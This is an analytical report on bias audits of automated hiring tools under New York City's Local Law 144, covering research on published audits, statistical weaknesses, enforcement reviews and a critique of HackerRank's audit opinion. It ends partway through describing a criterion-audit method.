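An auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool. These records can come from several employers, and an employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The department does not set a minimum contribution or require the employers to have hired for the same kind of job. It also does not prescribe a time period or region, but an auditor who limits the data should explain why.

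If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that is not historical. The quoted phrase does not mean much, because statistical significance is a property of a difference between groups rather than of an audit. The department lets the auditor decide when there is enough historical data. It has set no requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". The published summary must explain where the test data came from.

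Employers often do not know their applicants' race or sex, and the rules bar auditors from inferring either one. Auditors leave out anyone whose race or sex is unknown and state how many people they left out.

### How researchers found the audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes how six researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public list of audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Finding one audit by a firm often led the team to others.

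Some employers also erased old audits by posting the new year's audit at the same web address. The team started saving permanent copies, but too late for one report, which disappeared before they could verify their data.

The researchers collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering tools from 22 vendors and work by 11 auditors. A report often covers several tools or jobs, so they counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit, for a total of 116. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them, so this figure alone does not show how many broke it.

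The researchers then combined all the results into one dataset, with a row for each group in each audit. They extracted some of the tables with software, copied the rest by hand, and checked every entry against the original. In some audits, the published selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. The researchers recorded these figures as published because they could not tell which number was wrong.

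### What the audits reported

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Used historical data | 75% | 44 reports |
| Used test data | 16% | 44 reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% | 44 reports |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | 116 audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | 116 audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% | 116 audits |
| No date of first use that the team could find | 86% | 116 audits |

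Slightly more than half of the audits contain a ratio that would fail the four-fifths rule. But a complete audit contains up to 23 ratios (two by sex, seven by race and 14 by both), and many of the groups are small, so an audit can contain a low ratio by chance. When Gerchick and colleagues counted the tables by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, only 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of these was a comparison by sex alone, which usually involves two large groups and is therefore much less likely to produce a low ratio by chance. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which groups did well or badly. This is roughly what one would expect if some of the low ratios reflect discrimination and others reflect small samples, but the published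 ratios alone are not enough to tell which are which.

An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the rules tell the auditor to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of the audits with such ratios were done by DCI Consulting Group, on HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI combined its data in a way that sometimes made a group without the highest rate the standard of comparison. The researchers describe only one other case, at ZoomInfo, where the auditor seems to have divided by the highest rate among groups larger than 2%. A smaller group with a higher rate then came out above 1. This method is arguably better because it stops a handful of people from setting the standard, but it doesn't follow the rules.

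The 54% is therefore a poor guide to how many auditors misread the rule. DCI wrote only 20% of the reports, but some of its reports contain many audits. Those reports get extra weight in every percentage calculated by audit, including the 53% with a ratio below 0.8.

The missing dates are a clearer failing, because the law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether an employer that relies on test data has used the tool long enough to have its own records. The team also could not find the auditor's name for 3.4% of audits or the job in question for 62%, though the law does not require employers to publish the job.

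The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have skipped the yearly audit, stopped using or selling the tool, or posted the new report somewhere the team did not look. Nearly all the successors used the same auditor and the same type of data as the earlier reports. Some appear to have used data from the same period as the earlier report, so they could provide little information about the tool's recent use.

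### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In several audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. The rules require auditors to count these applicants but exclude them from the impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the ratios could change if the missing race and sex data were known.

Suppose a group *a* has $a_{app}$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $a_{sel}$, and that *x* other applicants did not give their race. Imagine that all *x* of them belong to group *a*. The group then has $a_{app} + x$ members. Its selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all the extra people and highest if it selected them all:

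$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate of } a \;\le\; \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

Assuming that the selection rate of the most selected group stays the same, dividing both ends of the range by that rate gives a lower and an upper bound for the impact ratio.

A hypothetical tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. Another 50 applicants' group is unknown. Group A's selection rate is 0.5 throughout.

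| Assumption about the 50 | B's selection rate | B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as the rules require | 45/100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All in B, none selected | 45/150 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All in B, all selected | 95/150 = 0.63 | 1.27 |
| One third in B, none of those selected | 45/116.7 = 0.39 | 0.77 |
| One third in B, all of those selected | 61.7/116.7 = 0.53 | 1.06 |

The employer would publish a comfortable 0.90, but because of the missing people, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. At the top of that range, B becomes the most selected group and A's impact ratio is 0.5/0.63, or 0.79, so group A could also be at a disadvantage that the published figure doesn't show.

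When the researchers did this for every ratio in the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the lower bounds fell below 0.8. The share dropped to 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. That assumption is the "one third" case in the table, because B makes up a third of the known applicants.

The researchers call the bounds behind the 70% figure demonstrative. The calculation assumes, for each group in turn, that everyone who declined to give their race belongs to that group and that the tool rejected them all. This is very unlikely for any one group and impossible for every group at once, so the 70% does not describe a situation that could occur. The figure also includes ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, and groups with so few known members that a few missing people are enough to make any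 ratio possible.

The milder assumption also has problems, because the team's reading of earlier research suggested that people who withhold their race probably differ from those who give it. Still, the figures show that a ratio of 0.9 offers little reassurance when a large share of applicants are missing from the data.

Other data could in principle narrow the range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) develops bounds from substitutes for race, such as where people live, when nobody recorded race itself. But in its lending example, the range remained quite large even with both location and income. Auditors in New York cannot use this method because they may not use inferred data.

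### Random scores and repeated results

A minority of the reports are based on test data. In at least one of these, Conductor AI's 2024 audit for the company Landed, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, so with enough of them, all the impact ratios will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

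Random scores probably do not satisfy the law, which defines a bias audit as including "the testing of an automated employment decision tool". But the department's only requirement for test data is that the auditor explain how they obtained it, and an auditor could meet that requirement by disclosing that they used a random number generator.

When an audit uses historical data, it is hard to tell whose data it is. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted audits with identical numbers and no indication that the results were the same, which they call "silent duplicates". Audits of HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to share some underlying analyses. Other duplicates appeared within a single report, where a group's results were the same at two different cut-offs. DCI conducted all the audits that contained duplicates, and all but one of those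 reports concerned HireVue tools.

The duplicates may be legitimate, because the rules allow employers to share an audit that uses pooled data. But someone applying to JetBlue wants to know how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants, and can't tell how many of the people in the audit applied to the airline.

### What pooling can hide

A tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have equal selection rates overall. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* to explain why a pooled impact ratio can mislead. They also obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

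Across all positions, Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. The researchers then examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had given their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, since testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants (17.6% without the correction). About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

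This also fills a gap in the Northeastern team's audit, because pymetrics' pre-release check used past players rather than real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues show that this check was not enough for many real positions.

Their own figures have a common weakness, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. They believe they are undercounting, partly because they had to drop positions where too few people had disclosed their race. That is plausible for the number of affected people, but the ratios could be too high or too low if disclosure differed between successful and unsuccessful applicants.

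The researchers want auditors to measure adverse impact for each position, and note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and separate results. Separate samples are smaller, though, and a small employer may never have enough applicants for a useful audit of one job, which is a good reason to allow pooling. An auditor could report the pooled ratio alongside separate results for every position or employer with enough data.

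### Why the median is the wrong cut-off

An auditor of a scoring tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median, in effect treating the employer as if it advances half of its applicants. An employer with 1,000 applicants and ten interview slots advances only 1% of them.

The department's first draft had compared groups' average scores. The median came in with the second draft, and in Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, researchers at the audit firm Holistic AI argue that neither measure reliably detects bias. (Holistic AI later became one of the most common auditors under the law.) One of their examples has two groups with the same average and the same median, 50, but a different spread. If the standard deviation is 6 in group A and 14 in group B, and the scores follow a bell curve, the results are as follows:

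| Cut-off score | Group A above it | Group B above it | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 88% | 69% | 0.79, for B |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 57 | 12% | 31% | 0.39, for A |

The audit would show perfect equality, but an employer that set a low bar would disadvantage group B, and one that set a high bar would disadvantage group A much more severely.

Filippi and colleagues also used data from a recruitment company that scored candidates from 0 to 100 and advanced those above 50. The data covered ten models and included the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. Comparing each model by sex and by ethnicity gives 20 cases. In four of them, using the median instead of the real cut-off changed whether some group's impact ratio fell below 0.8. In three of those four, a ratio was below 0.8 only at the real cut-off, and in the other it was below 0.8 only at the median.

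Some of the four cases are stronger evidence than others. In one, the ratio for Black candidates went from 0.800 at the median to 0.786 at the cut-off, a trivial change that happened to cross the 0.8 threshold. In another, the ratio for people of two or more ethnicities fell from 0.85 to 0.75, a more important change. The company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, so the two measures would probably agree more often here than at an employer that takes only the top few candidates.

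Holistic AI's researchers suggest two replacements, the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would detect the problem in the table's example, but in their simplest form they give equal weight to cut-offs that no employer would choose. The researchers accept that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it. Pooling makes this harder, because employers who share a tool may set different cut-offs. In that case, a graph of the ratio at every cut-off would let each employer and applicant find the ratio that applies to them.

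### Audits that "passed"

The city sets no pass mark, but some auditors and vendors announce a pass anyway. One audit that relied entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every item green, meaning "clear". The vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the audit's public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

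The auditor BABL AI stated whether a tool had "passed" various standards. It did this in audits of Eightfold's matching model, where data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool in any respect. This may reflect which audits get published rather than how BABL AI works, because an employer has to post an audit only if it uses the tool. An employer that receives a bad result can drop the tool and publish nothing. For the same reason, the public audits as a whole probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

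A pass of this kind gives the reader even less information than a ratio, which at least comes with a formula that others can check.

### The ten recommendations

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws, three of which would make audits easier to find and read. They recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place, and also post a copy at a standard address on their own sites. Old audits should stay online. All audits should use a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version, its date of first use and the period the data covers. These three recommendations are the easiest to accept because they would cost little and would have saved the researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent. However, they would not improve the quality of the audits themselves.

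Auditors should explain how they combined data from different employers and measure disparities across the whole range of scores, paying attention to the cut-offs employers actually use. The work on pymetrics and on the median strongly supports this. Auditors should also report selection rates and impact ratios for applicants of unknown race or sex, and publish bounds like the ones above.

Gerchick and colleagues hope the first part of this would help narrow the bounds, but it may not help much. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example knows that the tool selected 22 of the 50 unknown applicants. The 28 it rejected could all belong to group B, and the 22 it selected to group A. B's impact ratio would then be 0.64, barely above the original lower bound of 0.60. The only real remedy is to persuade more applicants to give their race and sex.

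The ten recommendations do not include reporting a margin of error due to chance, a surprising omission given how small many of the groups are. The simulated audits in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) illustrate why this matters. In these audits, which used US census data, the auditor tries several ways of making a model fairer and recommends one. Hiding some people's race and sex from these methods changed the recommendation 37% of the time, but rerunning the audit with complete data, a different random seed and a fresh sample changed it 54% of the time. Tomar kept the full records for measuring the results, so the experiment does not show that missing data is harmless in New York, where auditors lack the records they need for the measurement itself. Still, Tomar's proposal that an audit publish each figure next to the variation one would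 expect anyway would suit impact ratios well.

The researchers also want audits to cover more characteristics, such as disability, pregnancy and age. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had argued, while the rules were still in draft, that the federal race and sex categories should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The case is strong in principle because the law already prohibits discrimination on these grounds, but applicants may be even less willing to disclose a disability than their race, and each new characteristic creates more small groups. A paired test might work better here than another table of impact ratios.

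Official guidelines on when an auditor may announce a pass or a fail would be the hardest proposal to carry out. They would prevent some of the misleading claims, but somebody would have to decide which ratio, cut-off and amount of missing data are acceptable, and New York avoided those decisions. Gerchick and colleagues concede that many of their recommendations depend on agreement about unresolved questions.

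The remaining three recommendations are better access for auditors, a published account of who at the company reviews the results and acts on them, and real enforcement. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that auditors mostly have to trust the data the auditee gives them, a problem that better access would help with. An employer could supply records that make its tool look fairer than it is, and every calculation in the audit would still be correct. To check that the data is genuine, they suggest that the regulator randomly select a small share of audited systems and run each one alongside its developers and auditors. This would cost much less than examining every tool in depth, and the chance of selection might deter other employers from supplying misleading data.

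## How New York City checked its published audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, looked at 32 companies in its one sizeable review of published audits and found one problem. The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which examines the work of state and local agencies, looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

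The Comptroller's office published this comparison in December 2025, in a review of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Two firms have described the review in some detail. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is a law firm's alert to its clients. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, comes from DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits and did some of those that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The review may have covered some of DCI's own work, because the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. The two firms agree on the main figures, but both gain business if employers expect tougher enforcement, so their predictions call for caution.

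### Why the two reviews differed

The state auditors blamed the department's procedures. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. According to DLA Piper, the department used neither when deciding whether the 32 companies had complied.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. She also said the department had consulted the technology office when writing the rules, so the department knew it could ask that office for help.

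The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Neither firm says how many fell into each category or how many companies were involved, so one cannot conclude that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, a count of one problem looks far too low. Most of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked the required date of first use, so a reviewer who checked only for that date would probably have found more than one omission.

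Other disagreements would have remained even with careful use of the workbook, because the rules leave so much to the auditor. Two competent reviewers could disagree, for example, about whether an audit based on random scores is a violation. A reviewer who has only the published summary can check only that the required figures are there and that the ratios follow from the counts. The reviewer can't tell from it whether the auditor left out inconvenient records or owns shares in the vendor. The state auditors therefore recommended that the department interview people, ask for demonstrations of the tools, and read the supporting documentation.

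### Two complaints in two years

The department mostly waits for complaints. It received only two about hiring tools during the period under review, according to Hoodline (2026). The state auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with made-up complaints. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and Timko and Schmidt report that one was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

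The helpline's failures cannot be the main reason there were so few complaints. If it lost three quarters of real complaints too, the two that got through would imply only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with thousands of employers.

A more likely reason is that applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about. Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about a tool at least ten business days before using it. In its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and any notice they received. An applicant whose employer sent no notice has the clearest grounds for complaint but is the least likely to know which tool was used, or that one was used at all.

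The state auditors made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better training and tracking, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. Timko and Schmidt list three things it declined to do (one of them is presumably the recommendation it accepted in part):

- find out why there were so few complaints
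- set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about
- fully investigate the possible violations that the state auditors had found, although it might look at some of them

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The state auditors did not prove widespread non-compliance either. They found possible violations at companies that someone else had picked, and no one has ruled on them. But the department had little chance of seeing widespread non-compliance if it existed, because it had only two complaints and a review of companies that had all posted an audit. It had learned almost nothing about employers that had posted none.

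Sources also disagree about whether the department may proactively look for violations. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded to the law, write that the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers and job seekers no right to sue. Both could be right if the department's general powers allow what Local Law 144 does not mention. The department needs no special power to read employers' websites, and an easy place to begin checking renewals would be the employers for which Gerchick and colleagues found a 2023 audit but no later one.

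### Who decides whether the law applies

An employer has to publish an audit only if its tool falls under the law, and in practice the employer makes that decision itself. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The department's slides for auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), give an example of each way a tool can meet this test:

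- Résumé-screening software alone determines who gets an interview.
- The software and human reviewers both score applicants, and the software's score has more weight.
- People choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

New York City's audit law applies if an employer gives the software's score 51% of the weight and a human reviewer's score 49%. If the employer changes the weights to 50% each, the law stops applying because the software no longer counts for more than any other factor, though hardly any applicant's result would change. Two employers can also use identical software and have different duties, so an outsider cannot tell which of them needs an audit without knowing how each one weighs the scores.

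The law also does not cover tools that search a résumé bank or choose whom to invite to apply, because it protects only people who have already applied for a specific job. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) points out that a scoring formula is also exempt if a person sets its weights by hand, even if that person sets them to discriminate.

The "substantially assist" test was controversial from the start. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments the department received on its final draft. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry wanted to keep it. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition.

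### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for audits as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues gave them 391 employers, drawn at random from a list mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students found.

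Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

Among employers that needed an audit, the share that had posted one could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 were using a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 14 were. The data therefore do not show that the other 95% were breaking the law. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, because the outsider does not know whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The second column of the table below applies the department's guidance to each.

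| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
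| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the audit somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the posting must be clear and conspicuous |

The researchers also wrote to the employers, with help from the advocacy group Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the search had missed. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Employers that answered were probably more confident of their position than those that did not, so the 23 replies are weak evidence about the employers that did not answer.

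There is better evidence that some employers keep audits private. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered system and then refused to post it. This can be in an employer's financial interest, even though it is unlawful. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that continues for a year (the law does not make clear whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts separately). A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs.

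If employers hide bad results, published audits should make hiring tools look better than they are, and the early evidence suggested this. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors in the interviews believed that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the search began and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. But Gerchick and colleagues, who kept looking for another year, found at least one low ratio in about half of the audits they collected, so some employers evidently do publish results that could be used against them.

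Lawyers also have reasons to keep the results private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged" review of their existing audits, protected by lawyer-client confidentiality, to find and fix gaps before they become liabilities. Such a review may well improve an audit, but the public will not learn what was wrong with it.

### What the auditors said about their work

Groves and colleagues conducted their 16 interviews with auditors and others who worked with the law between July and December 2023, after sending 42 invitations. The sample is small and covers only the first six months of enforcement, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the draft rules. Their study is a companion to the Cornell one, so the two are not entirely separate evidence. Even so, the interviews provide information that no published summary could.

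The biggest practical problem was getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get them, and others ran into nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers. Another auditor had clients who supplied only a little data at first and gave full access once the early results suggested a problem. More data normally improves an audit, but if clients provide it only after a bad result, a client with a misleadingly good first result would never supply the data that might overturn it.

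An auditor could easily cheat by selecting favorable data. The auditor who had pressed the vendor said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would never do so.

Auditors also reported that some of their peers still used names to infer applicants' race or sex, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were men, because about half of Americans are. If the client then labelled applicants at random, the two groups would have had similar selection rates however much the tool disadvantaged women.

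### What counts as independent

The department's guidance defines an independent auditor as someone who "exercises objective and impartial judgment". Beyond that, the rules exclude only people with ties to the tool, the employer or the vendor. A vendor may hire an auditor for its own tool, so an audit fee evidently does not count as such a tie. Auditors need no particular qualifications.

Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that employers had done some early audits in-house, reasoning that a different department of the same company counted as independent. The guidance rules this out, but a reviewer would have to ask who the auditor works for to catch it.

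The interviewees disagreed more about whether auditors should also give advice. Some saw no conflict in selling both audits and advice, while two who helped companies prepare for audits refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should only assess. The researchers found that people in this market did four kinds of work, often in combination: preparing a company for an audit, conducting the audit, advising the company on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else's audit was done properly. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such ban.

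The case for strict separation is that an auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason to be lenient. The same two interviewees found preparatory and wider advisory work more lucrative than helping with the audit alone. But one auditor said that working closely with clients improved their data enough to make a better audit possible. That is plausible for companies with messy records, which seem to be common. A rule could let one firm clean up the data and require another to do the audit, though small employers might struggle to pay for both.

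In January 2023, a member of the public warned the department that auditors would become an industry with its own economic interests, and argued that they should have to follow rules, as financial auditors do. The remarks appear on the city's page for *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Groves and colleagues similarly want standards of practice for auditors, a clearer definition of independence, and an oversight body like the one for US financial auditing. They also suggest that future laws put duties on vendors, which New York City could not easily do because most vendors are based elsewhere.

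### Enforcement under a new commissioner

The department has changed considerably since the state review. Its commissioner in 2026 is Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

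The department's visible efforts have so far gone to areas other than Local Law 144, although an existing law about AI would seem an obvious candidate for enforcement. The department's October 2026 AI proposal would regulate customer-service chatbots (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Its new research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, and Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* describes the division's future work as wage and hour enforcement. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a penalty under Local Law 144 since Levine took over.

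The rules for hiring audits have not changed either. In the summer of 2026 the city's website still listed the version that took effect in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no amendment to these rules. An amendment is still possible, because the chatbot proposal was not on the agenda either.

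The City Council has been more active. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI, with its own online portal and the power to recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. The office should fix the misdirected calls, but applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them still won't complain. The department could make faster progress with the 17 possible violations it declined to investigate fully in 2025, since the state auditors have already found them.

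## HackerRank's audit opinion, modelled on financial auditing

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios but does not require auditors to give a verdict. BABL AI, an Iowa firm, gives one anyway, in a form borrowed from financial auditing. In a financial audit, a company prepares its own accounts and an accounting firm states whether they follow accounting standards. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) applies the same arrangement to a bias test. HackerRank sells online coding tests to employers, and the audited tool tracks how a candidate's code changes during the test and flags attempts that suggest outside help. HackerRank states that the software never automatically rejects a flagged candidate and that the employer decides after receiving a report.

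### The parts of the opinion

The opinion is a letter to HackerRank dated 22 July 2024 and signed by Shea Brown, BABL AI's lead auditor. HackerRank had run the bias test itself in May 2023, on data from November 2022 to February 2023. BABL AI inspected documents, interviewed employees, watched some of the calculations and looked at samples of the data, but it lists no test of its own.

BABL AI compared this evidence with 14 criteria: eight about the disparate impact test, three about who at HackerRank is responsible for managing bias, and three about the company's risk assessment. HackerRank met all 14. Brown concluded that HackerRank's testing and results were "prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". This opinion covers the testing, and BABL AI states that it did not certify the software as "bias-free".

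BABL AI also did not decide whether the law covers the tool. HackerRank tells customers that this depends on how they use the tool. An employer that automatically rejects flagged candidates probably needs an audit, while one that treats a flag as one factor among many probably does not.

According to the fee statement, the fees pay for an assessment of compliance, and their payment is "unrelated to the decision rendered". This rules out the crudest conflict of interest, a fee that depends on a pass, but leaves the more common one, because a client that fails can hire a different auditor the next year.

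The test was 14 months old when Brown signed. BABL AI's criteria normally allow a year between the test and the start of the audit, and longer if the company can justify it. The law then lets employers rely on an audit for another year, by which time this data would be about two and a half years old. The detector may also have changed. According to HackerRank's July 2026 help page, *AI Plagiarism Detection*, the company automatically releases updates that bring a statistically significant improvement.

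### Guessed labels and test data

The letter ends with an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph that accountants use to draw attention to something without changing their conclusion. HackerRank did not have candidates' self-reported sex and race, so it used open-source software to guess both from their names. Wrong guesses put candidates in the wrong groups, which usually makes a real gap between groups look smaller. BABL AI warns that the data was limited in amount and quality and probably counts as test data.

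That label matters because the city's published guidance forbids auditors to infer race or sex. However, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that city officials, in a public question session and later exchanges, suggested that such inferences might be acceptable in test data, though not in historical data. Whether an auditor may use the same records with the same inferences could therefore depend on which kind of data they are called.

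Like the city's rules, BABL AI's criteria allow test data only when there is too little historical data. HackerRank's published justification is that its contracts protect customers' data, so it chose software that did not require sending the data to another vendor. That explains the choice of software but not why historical data was insufficient. HackerRank may have given BABL AI a better reason in private. HackerRank tells customers that it used test data "for this first year" and would probably need their historical data later, but that statement was still on its website in August 2025, more than two years after the test.

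Another 1,053 candidates had no race label. Gerchick and colleagues' method for bounding the effect of missing data gives an idea of how much these candidates could change the impact ratio. If they have the same racial mix as the others, about 217 are Black. If the software flagged all 217, the impact ratio for Black candidates would fall from 0.89 to 0.74.

### What the flag rates leave open

These are HackerRank's results by race, leaving out three Native American candidates. The last column is the share of each group that was not flagged, divided by the same share for Hispanic candidates.

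| Group | Candidates | Not flagged | Flagged | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,127 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0.97 |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.90 |
| Black | 1,070 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0.89 |

Every impact ratio is above 0.8, yet the software flagged Black candidates 1.7 times as often as Hispanic ones. The gap is about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The ratios are high because HackerRank defined the favourable outcome as not being flagged, and most people in every group are not flagged. A tool that flagged 2% of one group and 20% of another would still have an impact ratio of 0.82.

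BABL AI's criteria require a company to justify its definition of the favourable outcome and to calculate statistical significance, but a significant gap has no consequence under the criteria. The public summary gives only the word "PASS", without HackerRank's justification or the significance results.

The audit did not measure an honest candidate's chance of being falsely accused. HackerRank now puts the detector's precision at 85%, which means 15% of its flags are wrong. If that figure held for both Black and Hispanic candidates in the test, the software would have wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the Black candidates and 2.1% of the Hispanic ones. But if both groups cheated equally often, the software caught every cheat, and 85% of the flags on Hispanic candidates were right, then half the flags on Black candidates would be wrong, and about 12% of all Black candidates would be falsely accused.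 The impact ratio is 0.89 in both cases, so to tell them apart an auditor would need to find out who had really cheated, at least in a sample.

The posted tables also contain errors. The ratio for Black candidates appears as 0.866, but 0.762 divided by 0.860 is 0.886. A second table splits each race by sex, and its results and rough headcounts for white candidates match those for Asian candidates in the first table, and vice versa. The labels are almost certainly swapped in one of the tables, so a reader cannot tell which group the software flags more often. The second table also has identical rows for Black men and Black women, with 807 people in each. That makes 1,614 Black candidates, while the first table has 1,070. None of these errors brings a ratio below 0.8. HackerRank may have introduced them when it copied the report onto its website, but the website version is the one that applicants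 and employers can read.

### How the method works

Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI when they published the method behind such opinions, which they call a criterion audit. It has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works from questionnaires or interviews.
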